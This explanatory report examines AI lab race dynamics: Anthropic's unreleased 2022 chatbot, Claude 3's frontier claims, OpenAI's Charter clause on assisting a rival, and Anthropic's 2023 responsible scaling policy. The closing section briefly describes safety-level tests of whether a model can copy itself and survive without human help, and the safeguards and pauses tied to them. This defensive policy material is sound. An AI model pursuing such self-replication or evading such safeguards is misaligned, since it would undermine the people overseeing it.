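The idea that Claude hastened ChatGPT had circulated for years as a rumour. In an online discussion of Anthropic's March 2023 essay, one participant suggested that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but gave this only about a 30 per cent chance. According to Willison's summary, The New York Times had reported a month earlier that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, but the summary does not single out Anthropic. The Reuters story is stronger evidence for the rumour because four people with some knowledge of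 events back it. However, those sources were unnamed and spoke more than three years later, when the two companies were bitter rivals competing to list their shares first.

Brockman gave a different reason for the launch, saying that OpenAI knew GPT-4 would be important and wanted to test its serving infrastructure with real users before releasing the model. He did not mention Anthropic in that answer. The need for a trial run explains why OpenAI might release a weaker model first, but not why the work had to be done in two weeks, which fear of a rival would explain. OpenAI could have had both motives, and an executive who wanted to launch early for competitive reasons could easily have found the engineering argument useful.

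If the Reuters account is right, the rumours brought forward the release of OpenAI's chatbot by at most three and a half months, from March 2023 to November 2022. They did not give OpenAI the idea. Brockman's account is consistent with a smaller effect, since OpenAI might have wanted a trial run that winter anyway.

Brockman also noted that OpenAI waited six months between finishing GPT-4 and launching it, so both OpenAI and Anthropic had strong unreleased models in the autumn of 2022. Amodei told Kamath that "a couple of other companies" could see how powerful such models were at the time. Anthropic's private chatbot was one of several whose release could have started a race.

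### Google's caution

Google presented LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, at its developer conference in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, but did not offer it to the public. LaMDA made headlines in June 2022 when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that it was sentient. That August, Google began letting people sign up for a tightly limited demonstration.

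After ChatGPT appeared, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether they had missed an opportunity. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and had to move more conservatively. People rely on Google's search engine for correct answers, so a chatbot that made things up, as language models often do, would hurt Google far more than it would hurt OpenAI, which few people had heard of.

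Google's caution did not last. In the same month, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA. Bard's promotional material contained an error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Dean's worry about reputation had been reasonable, but Google still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

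Google's stated reason for holding back LaMDA was that bad answers could damage its reputation, a concern that would have disappeared if LaMDA had been reliably accurate in 2021. Anthropic feared that launching its chatbot would lead rivals to race. That fear would have applied to a flawless chatbot too, and arguably more strongly, since a better product would put more pressure on rivals.

In practice the two motives are hard to tell apart. Both companies kept their chatbots from the public until OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and both released them within four months. Once a competitor has released a chatbot, holding back no longer prevents a race, and looking slow may hurt a company more than looking careless. Anthropic's stated uncertainty about safety also overlaps with Google's concern about bad answers. The cases differ mostly in what executives have said about them. Dean described Google's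 reasons within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, whereas Amodei gave his fullest explanation years later.

Google's rivals at least knew that it was holding something back, but they did not follow its example. Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot the day after Google announced Bard. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". This comes close to exploitation, since Microsoft was openly going after a market where Google had been slow. But Google had never presented its caution as an example for others.

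### Could OpenAI have responded to a secret?

People outside Anthropic knew about Claude in 2022. Brown and his interviewers at Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman had run until 2019, recalled that people there could use the Slack bot. No public evidence shows that the rumours reached Altman by that route, but people are likely to gossip about a model that friends and investors can use, and such gossip spreads more easily than a company's reasons for not selling the model.

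If the Reuters account is accurate, OpenAI had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and acted as though a launch might be close. Nothing in the account suggests Altman knew that Anthropic had been holding Claude back for months, and without knowing this, he could not have matched its restraint. His haste also doesn't fit the usual meaning of exploiting a rival's restraint, because he seems to have thought he was racing Anthropic rather than taking advantage of its absence from the market.

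It is not clear that announcing the decision would have helped. Anthropic might have calmed OpenAI by publicly promising not to launch until someone else did, since OpenAI would then have had no reason to fear being upstaged by Anthropic. But OpenAI would also have known that it could be first whenever it liked, and the promise would have had no effect on Google or any other company that might launch a chatbot. Anthropic would also have had to reveal that it had a model worth withholding, which could have encouraged competitors to hurry.

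CSET touches on this difficulty in its study of costly signals, which advises leaders to consider how they reveal a capability as well as whether to reveal it. In a case study on the release of language models, the researchers praised Anthropic for delaying Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. They took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked. The study appeared in October 2023, after the delay had ended and rivals could no longer respond to it by waiting.

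Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, sat on OpenAI's board. That November, The New York Times reported that Altman had complained to her that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's approach to safety while praising Anthropic's. He worried about its effect on OpenAI while US regulators were investigating the company. The complaint suggests that a rival's reputation for restraint can make a company uncomfortable, but the praise for Anthropic did not lead OpenAI to hold anything back.

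Amodei estimates that the world "gained a few months" from Anthropic's decision. That is plausible if the alternative was a launch in the spring or summer of 2022. A well-received Claude could have pushed OpenAI and Google into releasing their chatbots earlier than they did, although a small launch by a little-known company might also have gone largely unnoticed. But if Anthropic had never trained Claude, Altman would have heard no rumours about it in November, and OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to launch its assistant with GPT-4. Anthropic may therefore have delayed the race by withholding Claude and then unintentionally hastened it by having built the model.

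## Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic never published a promise to stay behind its competitors, but critics accused it of breaking one in March 2024, when it released its Claude 3 models and advertised the best of them as ahead of its rivals. An early investor had talked with Dario Amodei and believed that Anthropic had made such a commitment.

People in this dispute often had different promises in mind. Anthropic could have undertaken:

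- never to build a frontier model;
- never to release one first, so that a competitor always reaches a given level of capability in public before Anthropic does;
- not to advance the frontier "meaningfully", which would allow a small lead;
- only to think carefully before each release.

### What Anthropic put in writing

Anthropic's published statements are the strongest evidence, because anyone can check the wording. They rule out a promise never to build a frontier model. Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 essay *Core views* that a major reason it existed was the need to do safety research on "frontier" systems.

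In writing, Anthropic promised little more than to think carefully before each release. It came closest to promising restraint when it explained its policy of leaving some research unpublished by saying "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and when it stated an aim "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". Neither remark mentions waiting for a competitor. Anthropic also wrote that it must "make every effort" to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies, but in the next sentence it warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier.

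The essay also announced that Anthropic planned to promise to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. That condition depends on how dangerous a model is, regardless of what competitors have released.

Amodei went somewhat further in interviews. Before Anthropic had a product, he told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, that the company should not race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations', and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In the August 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said "we didn't cause" the big acceleration of the previous winter. Listeners could reasonably infer that Anthropic was content to stay slightly behind, but Amodei did not rule out releasing a model a little better than anyone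 else's.

### What Amodei told people in private

The main evidence for a stronger promise comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and early investor in Anthropic. He said Amodei left him believing that Anthropic had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz took part in the conversation, and an investor has reason to remember what a founder tells him about strategy. However, nobody has published a record of what Amodei said, and Moskovitz's message describing the conversation is no longer online, according to someone who saw it. It is also unclear when the two men spoke. In *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant asked whether it was before or after Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023.

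The writer Gwern gave a more detailed account in the same discussion. He had talked with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scale and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. But as he understood it, the company would release only "second-best models" and wait for someone else to release a better one before catching up.

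Gwern described a promise never to release first, which is stricter than the one Moskovitz remembered. Releasing a model slightly better than every competitor's would break the promise Gwern described but not the one Moskovitz remembered. Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude had matched the policy, since Claude 2 was substantially weaker than GPT-4. His account also fits Anthropic's decision to keep its chatbot private in 2022. But he gave that account publicly about 17 months after the conversation, when he already knew what Moskovitz had said, and that may have affected his memory. A later critic of the company reported second-hand that Nishad Singh, another early investor and a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

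Employees' recollections conflict. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment work, wrote that he had studied the company's strategy before joining in 2023 and never got the impression that it wouldn't advance the state of the art. He remembered a strategy closer to "think carefully about when to do releases". Someone then relayed another employee's claim that the belief that Anthropic wouldn't advance the state of the art had been widespread in 2022. Hubinger replied that this misdescribed the situation and that staff had only been sharing general thoughts about strategy. Other employees reportedly said that staying off the leading edge had been a priority in practice for a time but never an explicit policy.

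An earlier report appears in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the March 2023 essay. A participant recounted a recent conversation with an employee, who said Anthropic wanted to be "near the front of the pack" so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. This account is also second-hand, but it predates Claude 3, so hindsight about that model can't have shaped it.

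The weakest evidence is what people around the company believed. Anthropic drew early money and recruits from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible. Several participants in the Claude 3 discussion said that many people in the movement had expected the company to stay slightly behind. A plan can turn into a promise as people repeat it. Hubinger, who had been part of this community since before Anthropic existed, recalled hearing the idea only once before Claude 3, from an outsider who had heard it from another outsider.

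The belief still helped Anthropic, because engineers who worry about AI would rather work for a company they think isn't racing. Even a participant who found Amodei's public statements fair agreed that the company had benefited from the belief.

Anthropic probably intended in 2022 to let others release first, and Amodei probably told some people so. Two people who spoke with him remember him saying something like this, and the company's conduct that year was consistent with it. It is much less certain whether he presented it as a commitment or as the current plan.

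### The release of Claude 3

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic announced three models, the largest being Claude 3 Opus. The company claimed that Opus "outperforms its peers" on most common tests, "leading the frontier of general intelligence", according to *Anthropic Releases Claude 3 Generative AI Models Claiming to Beat GPT-4* (2024). Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) says that Opus "sets a new standard" in reasoning, mathematics and coding. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, Willison (2024) called the results a really big deal because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release. He also noted that Anthropic had reported the scores itself.

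Opus's benchmark results were less impressive on closer inspection. Anthropic had mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compiled the published results and found that the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023 beat Opus on every test that both had taken. Opus's best claim to a lead was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions for which GPT-4 Turbo had no published score. Another participant tried several models on 267 word puzzles from The New York Times. GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the next model 17.7.

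Opus's reputation improved over the following weeks. By 12 April, many considered Claude 3 the strongest model available, according to the description of the podcast episode *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?* (2024).

Critics argued that either Opus was no better than its peers and Anthropic's advertising was false, or it was better and Anthropic had misled everyone it had allowed to believe that it would not push the frontier. They also pointed to a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

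Gwern thought the pitch didn't necessarily contradict what he had heard. He reasoned that a lab could train excellent models, release nothing better than the second-best model on the market, and still be so far ahead of everyone except the leader that no newcomer would spend billions to compete. Others found it hard to believe that investors would put in billions on the understanding that the company would never sell a better product than its main competitor.

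Judging by the test scores available at launch, Opus did not meaningfully advance the frontier, and it was doubtful whether it advanced the frontier at all. The release itself therefore did not break Moskovitz's version of the promise, but Anthropic's description of the model is hard to reconcile with that version. One critic thought the description should count when judging whether Anthropic kept its promise, since outsiders can hold a company to a commitment only if they can take its public claims at face value.

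### The defence of the release

Some defenders replied that Anthropic had never promised not to push the frontier, which is true of its published statements. Hubinger gave a fuller answer: the company had set out its intentions in its scaling policy. Under that policy, Anthropic could advance as fast as it liked, provided its safety measures kept up. Anthropic had announced this kind of commitment in March 2023, so it did not invent the principle to excuse Claude 3. But it didn't mention in the policy that it was replacing an earlier intention to stay behind the frontier. One reader had taken the document to mean that the company would scale responsibly while remaining "at or behind the frontier", and nothing in it contradicted that reading.

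A forum participant reportedly asked Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said that it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. If this report is accurate, Moskovitz's version is wrong about company policy after the launch, but the report doesn't settle what Amodei said in 2022.

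A rule about staying behind competitors forbids even a harmless advance, but permits a dangerous model once another company has released one. A rule based on danger allows the harmless advance and forbids the dangerous model, whatever competitors have released. In its scaling policy, Anthropic explicitly refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. One can reasonably argue that the rule based on danger is better, and Anthropic could have argued this openly when it changed course.

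Another defence was that a strong second company weakens a monopoly. If OpenAI alone had the best model, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment. Several comparable companies would have to share that investment and accept lower profits. This argument depends on Anthropic's success having taken money away from OpenAI, and one critic doubted that OpenAI had found it harder to raise money. A strong second company may instead have drawn more money into the field. It also means one more company would have to join any agreement to slow down.

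Based on the evidence, I think Anthropic had good reasons to reconsider once ChatGPT had started a race, but it should have said it was reconsidering.

In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, an early Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei set himself the standard of giving investors, employees and the outside world the correct expectations, "so no one is surprised by what you're doing". But Claude 3 surprised some people in all three groups.

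### Could rivals have responded?

Competitors could not match restraint they did not know about, as with the private chatbot of 2022. When Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was behind rather than holding back. If Anthropic had published a rule, competitors could have checked each launch against it.

It is also hard to show that Claude 3 made rivals hurry. *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative*, a forum essay of informed speculation by an outsider, considers how OpenAI could release its next model three months sooner. OpenAI could hardly cut the training, since the new model would have to beat Claude 3, so it would most likely save time on safety testing or product development. It could also move staff and computing power from other projects. The essay concludes that Claude 3 was unlikely to speed OpenAI up in this way, because it was not far ahead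 of other models and so put less pressure on OpenAI to change its plans drastically. Claude 3 could also have helped rivals by revealing a technical advance. The essay doubts that it contained any that was new to OpenAI, but concedes that only OpenAI's employees would know.

The dates do not settle the matter either. On 10 April 2024, five weeks after the launch, Willison's *Claude 3* listed a post about three major model releases within 24 hours. Companies prepare such releases for months, so Claude 3 can at most have influenced their timing. Willison had also wondered whether OpenAI would cut its prices. Opus cost more than GPT-4 Turbo, but the mid-tier Sonnet was cheaper than every version of GPT-4. Any commercial pressure may therefore have come as much from Anthropic's cheaper models as from Opus, the model in dispute.

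### Why a cautious lab might want to lead

When Anthropic announced Claude 3, it stated its "hypothesis" that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Part of the case is scientific. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic argued that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei gave the example of debate, a method in which two models argue and a human judges. He and his colleagues at OpenAI had written about it in 2018, but attempts to use it were hampered because the models could not argue coherently enough. Powerful models had also proved useful for explaining the inner workings of weaker ones.

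This is a good argument for having access to a frontier model, but not for selling one first, because the policy Gwern described would have allowed all the same research. Access and sales are linked, though, because a lab has to pay for its next model. Amodei accepted that models of the time cost on the order of $100 million, and his interviewer expected training runs of $10 billion within a few years. Amodei said Anthropic should not stay at the frontier if doing so cost too much, though he doubted that it would learn enough from less advanced models.

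The other part of the case is influence. Amodei hoped to make other organisations more like Anthropic, but his own best example suggests that a lab can have influence without leading. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed Anthropic's scaling policy within a few months. Anthropic published that policy in September 2023, when its best public model was Claude 2. If rivals did copy it, they copied a company with a weaker product than OpenAI's.

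In 2026 Anthropic's models have at times led capability rankings, and the company now makes clear that it wants to be at the frontier. In a passage that the online commenter kouteiheika quoted in December 2025, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, it would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than developers who care less about safety. But every lab that considers itself more careful than the others can reason the same way, and each one that acts on this reasoning adds to the competition the others face. The participant who reported the "front of the pack" remark in 2023 already feared that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding each other up. An article excerpted in Briefly's *The Only Thing Standing Between Humanity and AI Apocalypse Is ... Claude?* describes Anthropic as the top company most obsessed with safety, yet "pushing just as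 aggressively as its rivals".

A leading lab can also show governments what AI will soon be able to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic cites the thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that its Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 as evidence that capabilities are rising sharply, and asks governments to take legal powers to block dangerous deployments. A company far behind the frontier could not have supplied that evidence, although Anthropic also built the system it is warning about. After the Claude 3 launch, a critic in the forum discussion *Anthropic announces new SOTA Claude 3* argued that even a lab that must stay in the race could call for a worldwide pause and try to agree with other labs to slow down. Anthropic took up parts of that proposal in 2026, when it was already one of the leading labs.

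## Would OpenAI ever have had to stop competing and help a rival?

OpenAI published a much stronger promise in its Charter of April 2018, six years before critics argued over what Amodei had told people in private. The Charter said OpenAI feared that the late stages of developing AGI (artificial general intelligence) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we ...", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

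OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing with a rival it trusted, and to help it instead, if that rival came close to building AGI. An ordinary company would be unlikely to make that promise, but OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab with no product to sell, and it wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe AGI. The promise required no sacrifice at the time. OpenAI still intended to lead if it could, and wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.

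### Terms that OpenAI would have judged itself

OpenAI did not define "value-aligned". The term most naturally means that the other project must share the Charter's aims, which include benefits for everyone and no undue concentration of power. Most AI companies profess such aims, so the term could cover nearly all of them, or almost none if OpenAI also required agreement on contested questions such as military work. Competitors can judge a little more easily whether a project is "safety-conscious", because labs publish safety policies and test results. But they can't see whether a lab follows its policy when a deadline is near.

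Only the condition that a rival "comes close to building AGI" includes a number. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger "might be" a "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The words "typical" and "might" leave OpenAI free to choose another threshold. Someone would also have to forecast the progress of a project whose best models may be secret, and one careful forecaster could easily put its chances at 40 per cent while another put them at 60.

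Even an agreed forecast would not settle whether OpenAI must help, because the rival must be close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Suppose OpenAI gives a competitor a 55 per cent chance of success within two years and itself a 60 per cent chance. The competitor has passed the suggested threshold, but OpenAI can still say that it expects to build AGI first and owes no help.

OpenAI left everything else to "case-by-case agreements". Assistance could mean handing over model weights, lending engineers and computers, or just sharing safety research. The rival would have to agree too, and it might not want OpenAI's staff working on its project. Antitrust law could also be a problem, since two competitors would be agreeing that one of them should stop competing.

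The Charter does not specify who would judge any of this. OpenAI's nonprofit board was the most likely judge, since, according to Newsday, OpenAI had made it responsible for deciding when the company's own systems had reached AGI.

### Why help the lab that is winning?

The argument for the clause is that a leading lab has little time to spare for safety work. Suppose Lab A could finish an AGI system in 24 months at full speed, Lab B in 30 and Lab C in 33. A can spend up to six months on extra safety work and still finish before B does. If B withdraws, A has nine months to spare before C does. If B's engineers also shorten A's remaining work by three months, A has twelve.

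What B can offer A depends mostly on how far C is behind B. If C were only a week behind, B's withdrawal alone would give A just one more week. The Charter also doesn't require the leader to spend the extra time on safety. A could accept B's help and simply finish in 21 months, so OpenAI would have had to make caution a condition of its assistance.

The promise might also have slowed the race before any rival met its conditions. A rival that was sure OpenAI would eventually step aside would have less reason to hurry. But to be sure, it would have to believe that OpenAI would one day judge it safe, aligned and ahead.

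OpenAI would probably have found it hard to stop competing and help a rival, since people who think their own lab is the most careful see a rival's lead as a danger. Anthropic is the obvious example of a safety-conscious competitor, but its founders had left OpenAI, reportedly over its approach to safety. OpenAI would have had to declare that people who had rejected its judgment were fit to receive its help. Anthropic's leaders would have faced the same difficulty with OpenAI if they had made the same promise.

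Labs can also disagree about who is ahead. One may have the best model for programming while another has more computing power or a stronger system that it has not released. In a close race, each lab can find a measure on which it leads. Help from a trailing lab matters less when the leader is far ahead.

Investors were a smaller obstacle in 2018 than they are now. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the company's restructuring. Stepping aside would destroy much of that value. The nonprofit is the body best placed to honour the promise, but it would also lose a great deal by doing so. It owns roughly a quarter of the company, a stake worth close to $200 billion that funds its charitable work.

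### The approach to Anthropic in November 2023

OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival after its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. According to two people briefed on the matter, the board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined both (TechCentral, *OpenAI board 'approached Anthropic CEO about merger'*, 2023).

More detail emerged two years later from a deposition by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist and board member. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that, according to Sutskever's testimony, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger. The deal could have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said the talks collapsed because of "practical obstacles". The Marketing AI Institute, which covered the deposition,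 guessed that these probably involved both companies' complex agreements with investors.

Sutskever also testified that other directors were much more supportive of the merger than he was, and that Helen Toner had suggested it. Toner publicly disputed his account. There is good evidence that the contact took place, but it is unclear who proposed the merger or how seriously either side took it. Anthropic's reported excitement and Amodei's refusal are compatible, since he could have been interested until he saw the difficulties. Sutskever was under oath, but he was describing another company's mood two years after the event.

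The board was probably not acting on the Charter clause when it offered the company to the head of Anthropic, a smaller rival. The clause commits OpenAI to help a project that is about to build AGI before it does. In November 2023 OpenAI was ahead. GPT-4 was stronger than Anthropic's Claude 2, and The Decoder placed Anthropic in the second tier of the market. The board also urgently needed a chief executive, which explains the offer without reference to AGI. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, denied that it had dismissed Altman over safety.

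There is no public evidence that the board invoked the clause then, or that OpenAI has done so since. Still, the episode suggests how the promise might have worked. The directors used their legal power to dismiss their chief executive and open talks with a competitor, but Amodei said no, and Altman was back in charge within days. If the board had declared that Anthropic was close to AGI and deserved OpenAI's help, it would have needed the cooperation of much the same people.

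### Who could have enforced the promise?

Before 2025, there was little legal basis for holding OpenAI to the Charter. The Charter was a statement of principles, and OpenAI had signed no agreement entitling a rival to its help. State attorneys general supervise charities, but they would have struggled to turn a general duty to pursue a charitable mission into an order to assist a specific competitor.

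Microsoft had a reason to oppose OpenAI helping a rival. It invested in OpenAI in July 2019, fifteen months after the Charter appeared. For years, its agreements with OpenAI included a clause that would end its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording over time in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* and notes that the arrangement appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

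People have sometimes used "AGI clause" to refer to two OpenAI provisions, which would have applied at different times. One would have ended Microsoft's rights after OpenAI reached AGI. The other would have required OpenAI to help a competitor before anyone reached AGI, while Microsoft still held those rights and expected to profit from them. The first provision gave Microsoft no veto over helping a rival, but its history doesn't show whether another part of Microsoft's contracts did.

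The Charter gained more legal weight in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. In a memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General (2025) recorded that the new company would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Delaware's attorney general also agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the company use the Charter's principles, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

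On a narrow reading of the California text, OpenAI only has to keep the Charter on its website. Delaware's wording is stronger because the company is to use the principles. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but its terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so they give a rival no right to demand OpenAI's help. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity". She could perhaps argue that OpenAI had ignored its principles. A court would then have to define "value-aligned" and draft the details that OpenAI left for later, and it would probably be reluctant to do so.

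The agreements weaken one objection investors could raise. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI placed the stop-and-assist promise under the heading "Long-term safety", so there is a good argument that this rule would cover a decision to step aside. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security".

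The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company needs its approval for a merger. The nonprofit also has a safety and security committee that can halt releases. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice. OpenAI therefore has a working procedure for stopping a release but has not described one for helping a competitor.

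Most of the people who would use these powers sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026. After that, two of its 11 directors were not on the company's board, according to OpenAI Report Card, a critical review of the restructuring. The other nine would have to decide, as directors of the nonprofit, that the company they also direct should stop competing.

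### Had a rival reached the trigger by 2026?

In August 2026 Altman told Time magazine he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. One could argue from this that a rival had met the Charter's conditions. If OpenAI was months from AGI, a competitor with models of similar strength probably had a better-than-even chance of getting there within two years. Anthropic's models had led some rankings that year, and the company had been publishing safety commitments since 2023. By this argument, OpenAI should have stopped competing and offered to help.

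The argument is strongest on the two-year timeline. It relies on Altman's own prediction, and two years is a generous allowance for a company level with OpenAI or only slightly behind. But Altman was predicting what OpenAI would build, and if he was right, OpenAI would probably reach AGI first and the clause would not apply. Completing the argument would require showing that Anthropic was ahead in the work that leads to AGI, which a few months at the top of a public ranking do not establish.

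What Altman "would call" AGI is also probably not what OpenAI defined in 2018. That definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a model can impress its developers long before it does that. And Altman has a reason to sound optimistic as he prepares to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI can hardly tell investors that AGI is months away and then claim, for the purposes of the Charter, that nobody is close.

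OpenAI could also have disputed that Anthropic shared its values. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused in February 2026 to give the Trump administration unfettered military access to its models, and that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Either company could cite that episode as proof that the other was not value-aligned. And OpenAI could have argued that its withdrawal would gain Anthropic little time, because Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers were still competing.

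These replies make it reasonable to conclude that the clause did not bind OpenAI in 2026. But OpenAI could give the same replies in almost any close race. If Anthropic were clearly a year ahead, OpenAI could no longer claim to be first, but it could still question Anthropic's values or the forecast. I think OpenAI would keep the promise only if its board already wanted to.

### What Altman's new principles left out

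On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, in which its chief executive, Altman, listed five: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He did not mention stopping work to assist a rival.

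That sentence is closer to OpenAI's later proposal for shared capability limits than to its 2018 promise. It allows for a pause, perhaps a long one, but OpenAI would resume its own work afterwards. Altman gave no threshold or timetable. He also said he expected collaboration, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had used the word "commit".

Altman did not explain the omission, but his other arguments suggest a reason for it. He wrote that a handful of companies could come to control superintelligence, and that it would be much better for people to hold that power in a decentralised way. Desmarais reports that Altman, on his personal blog that month, compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued that nobody should have the ring. Under the 2018 plan, OpenAI would have helped one trusted project build AGI. Someone who now fears concentrated power more than a hurried race could sincerely reject that plan. Altman's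 new position also suits a company that sells AI to as many people as possible. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) raises the possibility that his stand against concentrated power was a response to political pressure and looming regulation.

Altman also called the nervousness about releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but he thought the episode had been useful because it led OpenAI to its strategy of releasing systems step by step so that society can adapt to each new level of capability. In 2018 OpenAI had worried that competition would leave too little time for precautions. Altman now emphasised giving society time to adapt, which a company can do while it continues to compete.

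Desmarais reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, which is a stronger claim than the documents support. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026 with the clause intact, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. Altman did not write that his principles replaced it. But OpenAI (2026) stated in a public policy agenda of 3 June that its work "is guided by five core principles", and listed the new ones.

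OpenAI has therefore neither withdrawn the promise nor shown that it still intends to keep it. Altman committed in April to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", so OpenAI should have said so if the clause no longer guides it. The company could confirm in a sentence that the clause still applies. Not For Private Gain asked it to include that confirmation in its first annual report on its mission, and to describe what it had done to prepare to carry out the clause.

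OpenAI may be able to change its Charter without much formality. Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or certain amendments to its certificate of incorporation. The memorandum does not list changes to the Charter's text. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover a rewritten clause. Removing the clause would at least prompt questions from the two states' attorneys general, who had accepted the restructuring partly because of the Charter.

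Not For Private Gain treats the clause as something that sets OpenAI apart from an ordinary AI company. Anthropic's best-known promises, by contrast, gave danger as the reason to stop and did not commit the company to helping whoever was ahead. Its original scaling policy of 2023 made further development depend on safeguards, and Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Anthropic could make such promises and still believe that it was the right company to build AGI, whereas OpenAI promised in 2018 to accept that someone else might be the right one to build it.

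## Did rivals adopt Anthropic's promise to stop if safeguards fell short?

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, in which it promised to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had issued similar policies, and 16 companies had made a related promise at a summit in Seoul. Anthropic's promise to stop had applied regardless of what its rivals were doing, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

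### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Level 1 covered obviously harmless systems, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its best model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe (something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach level 3 if it succeeded half the time on tests of whether it could begin to copy itself and survive without human help.

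Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a hostile state could do so only at significant expense. It could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get the model's help with a catastrophic attack. Anthropic committed to pausing training, delaying release or both if it could build a model but could not meet the requirements for that model's level.

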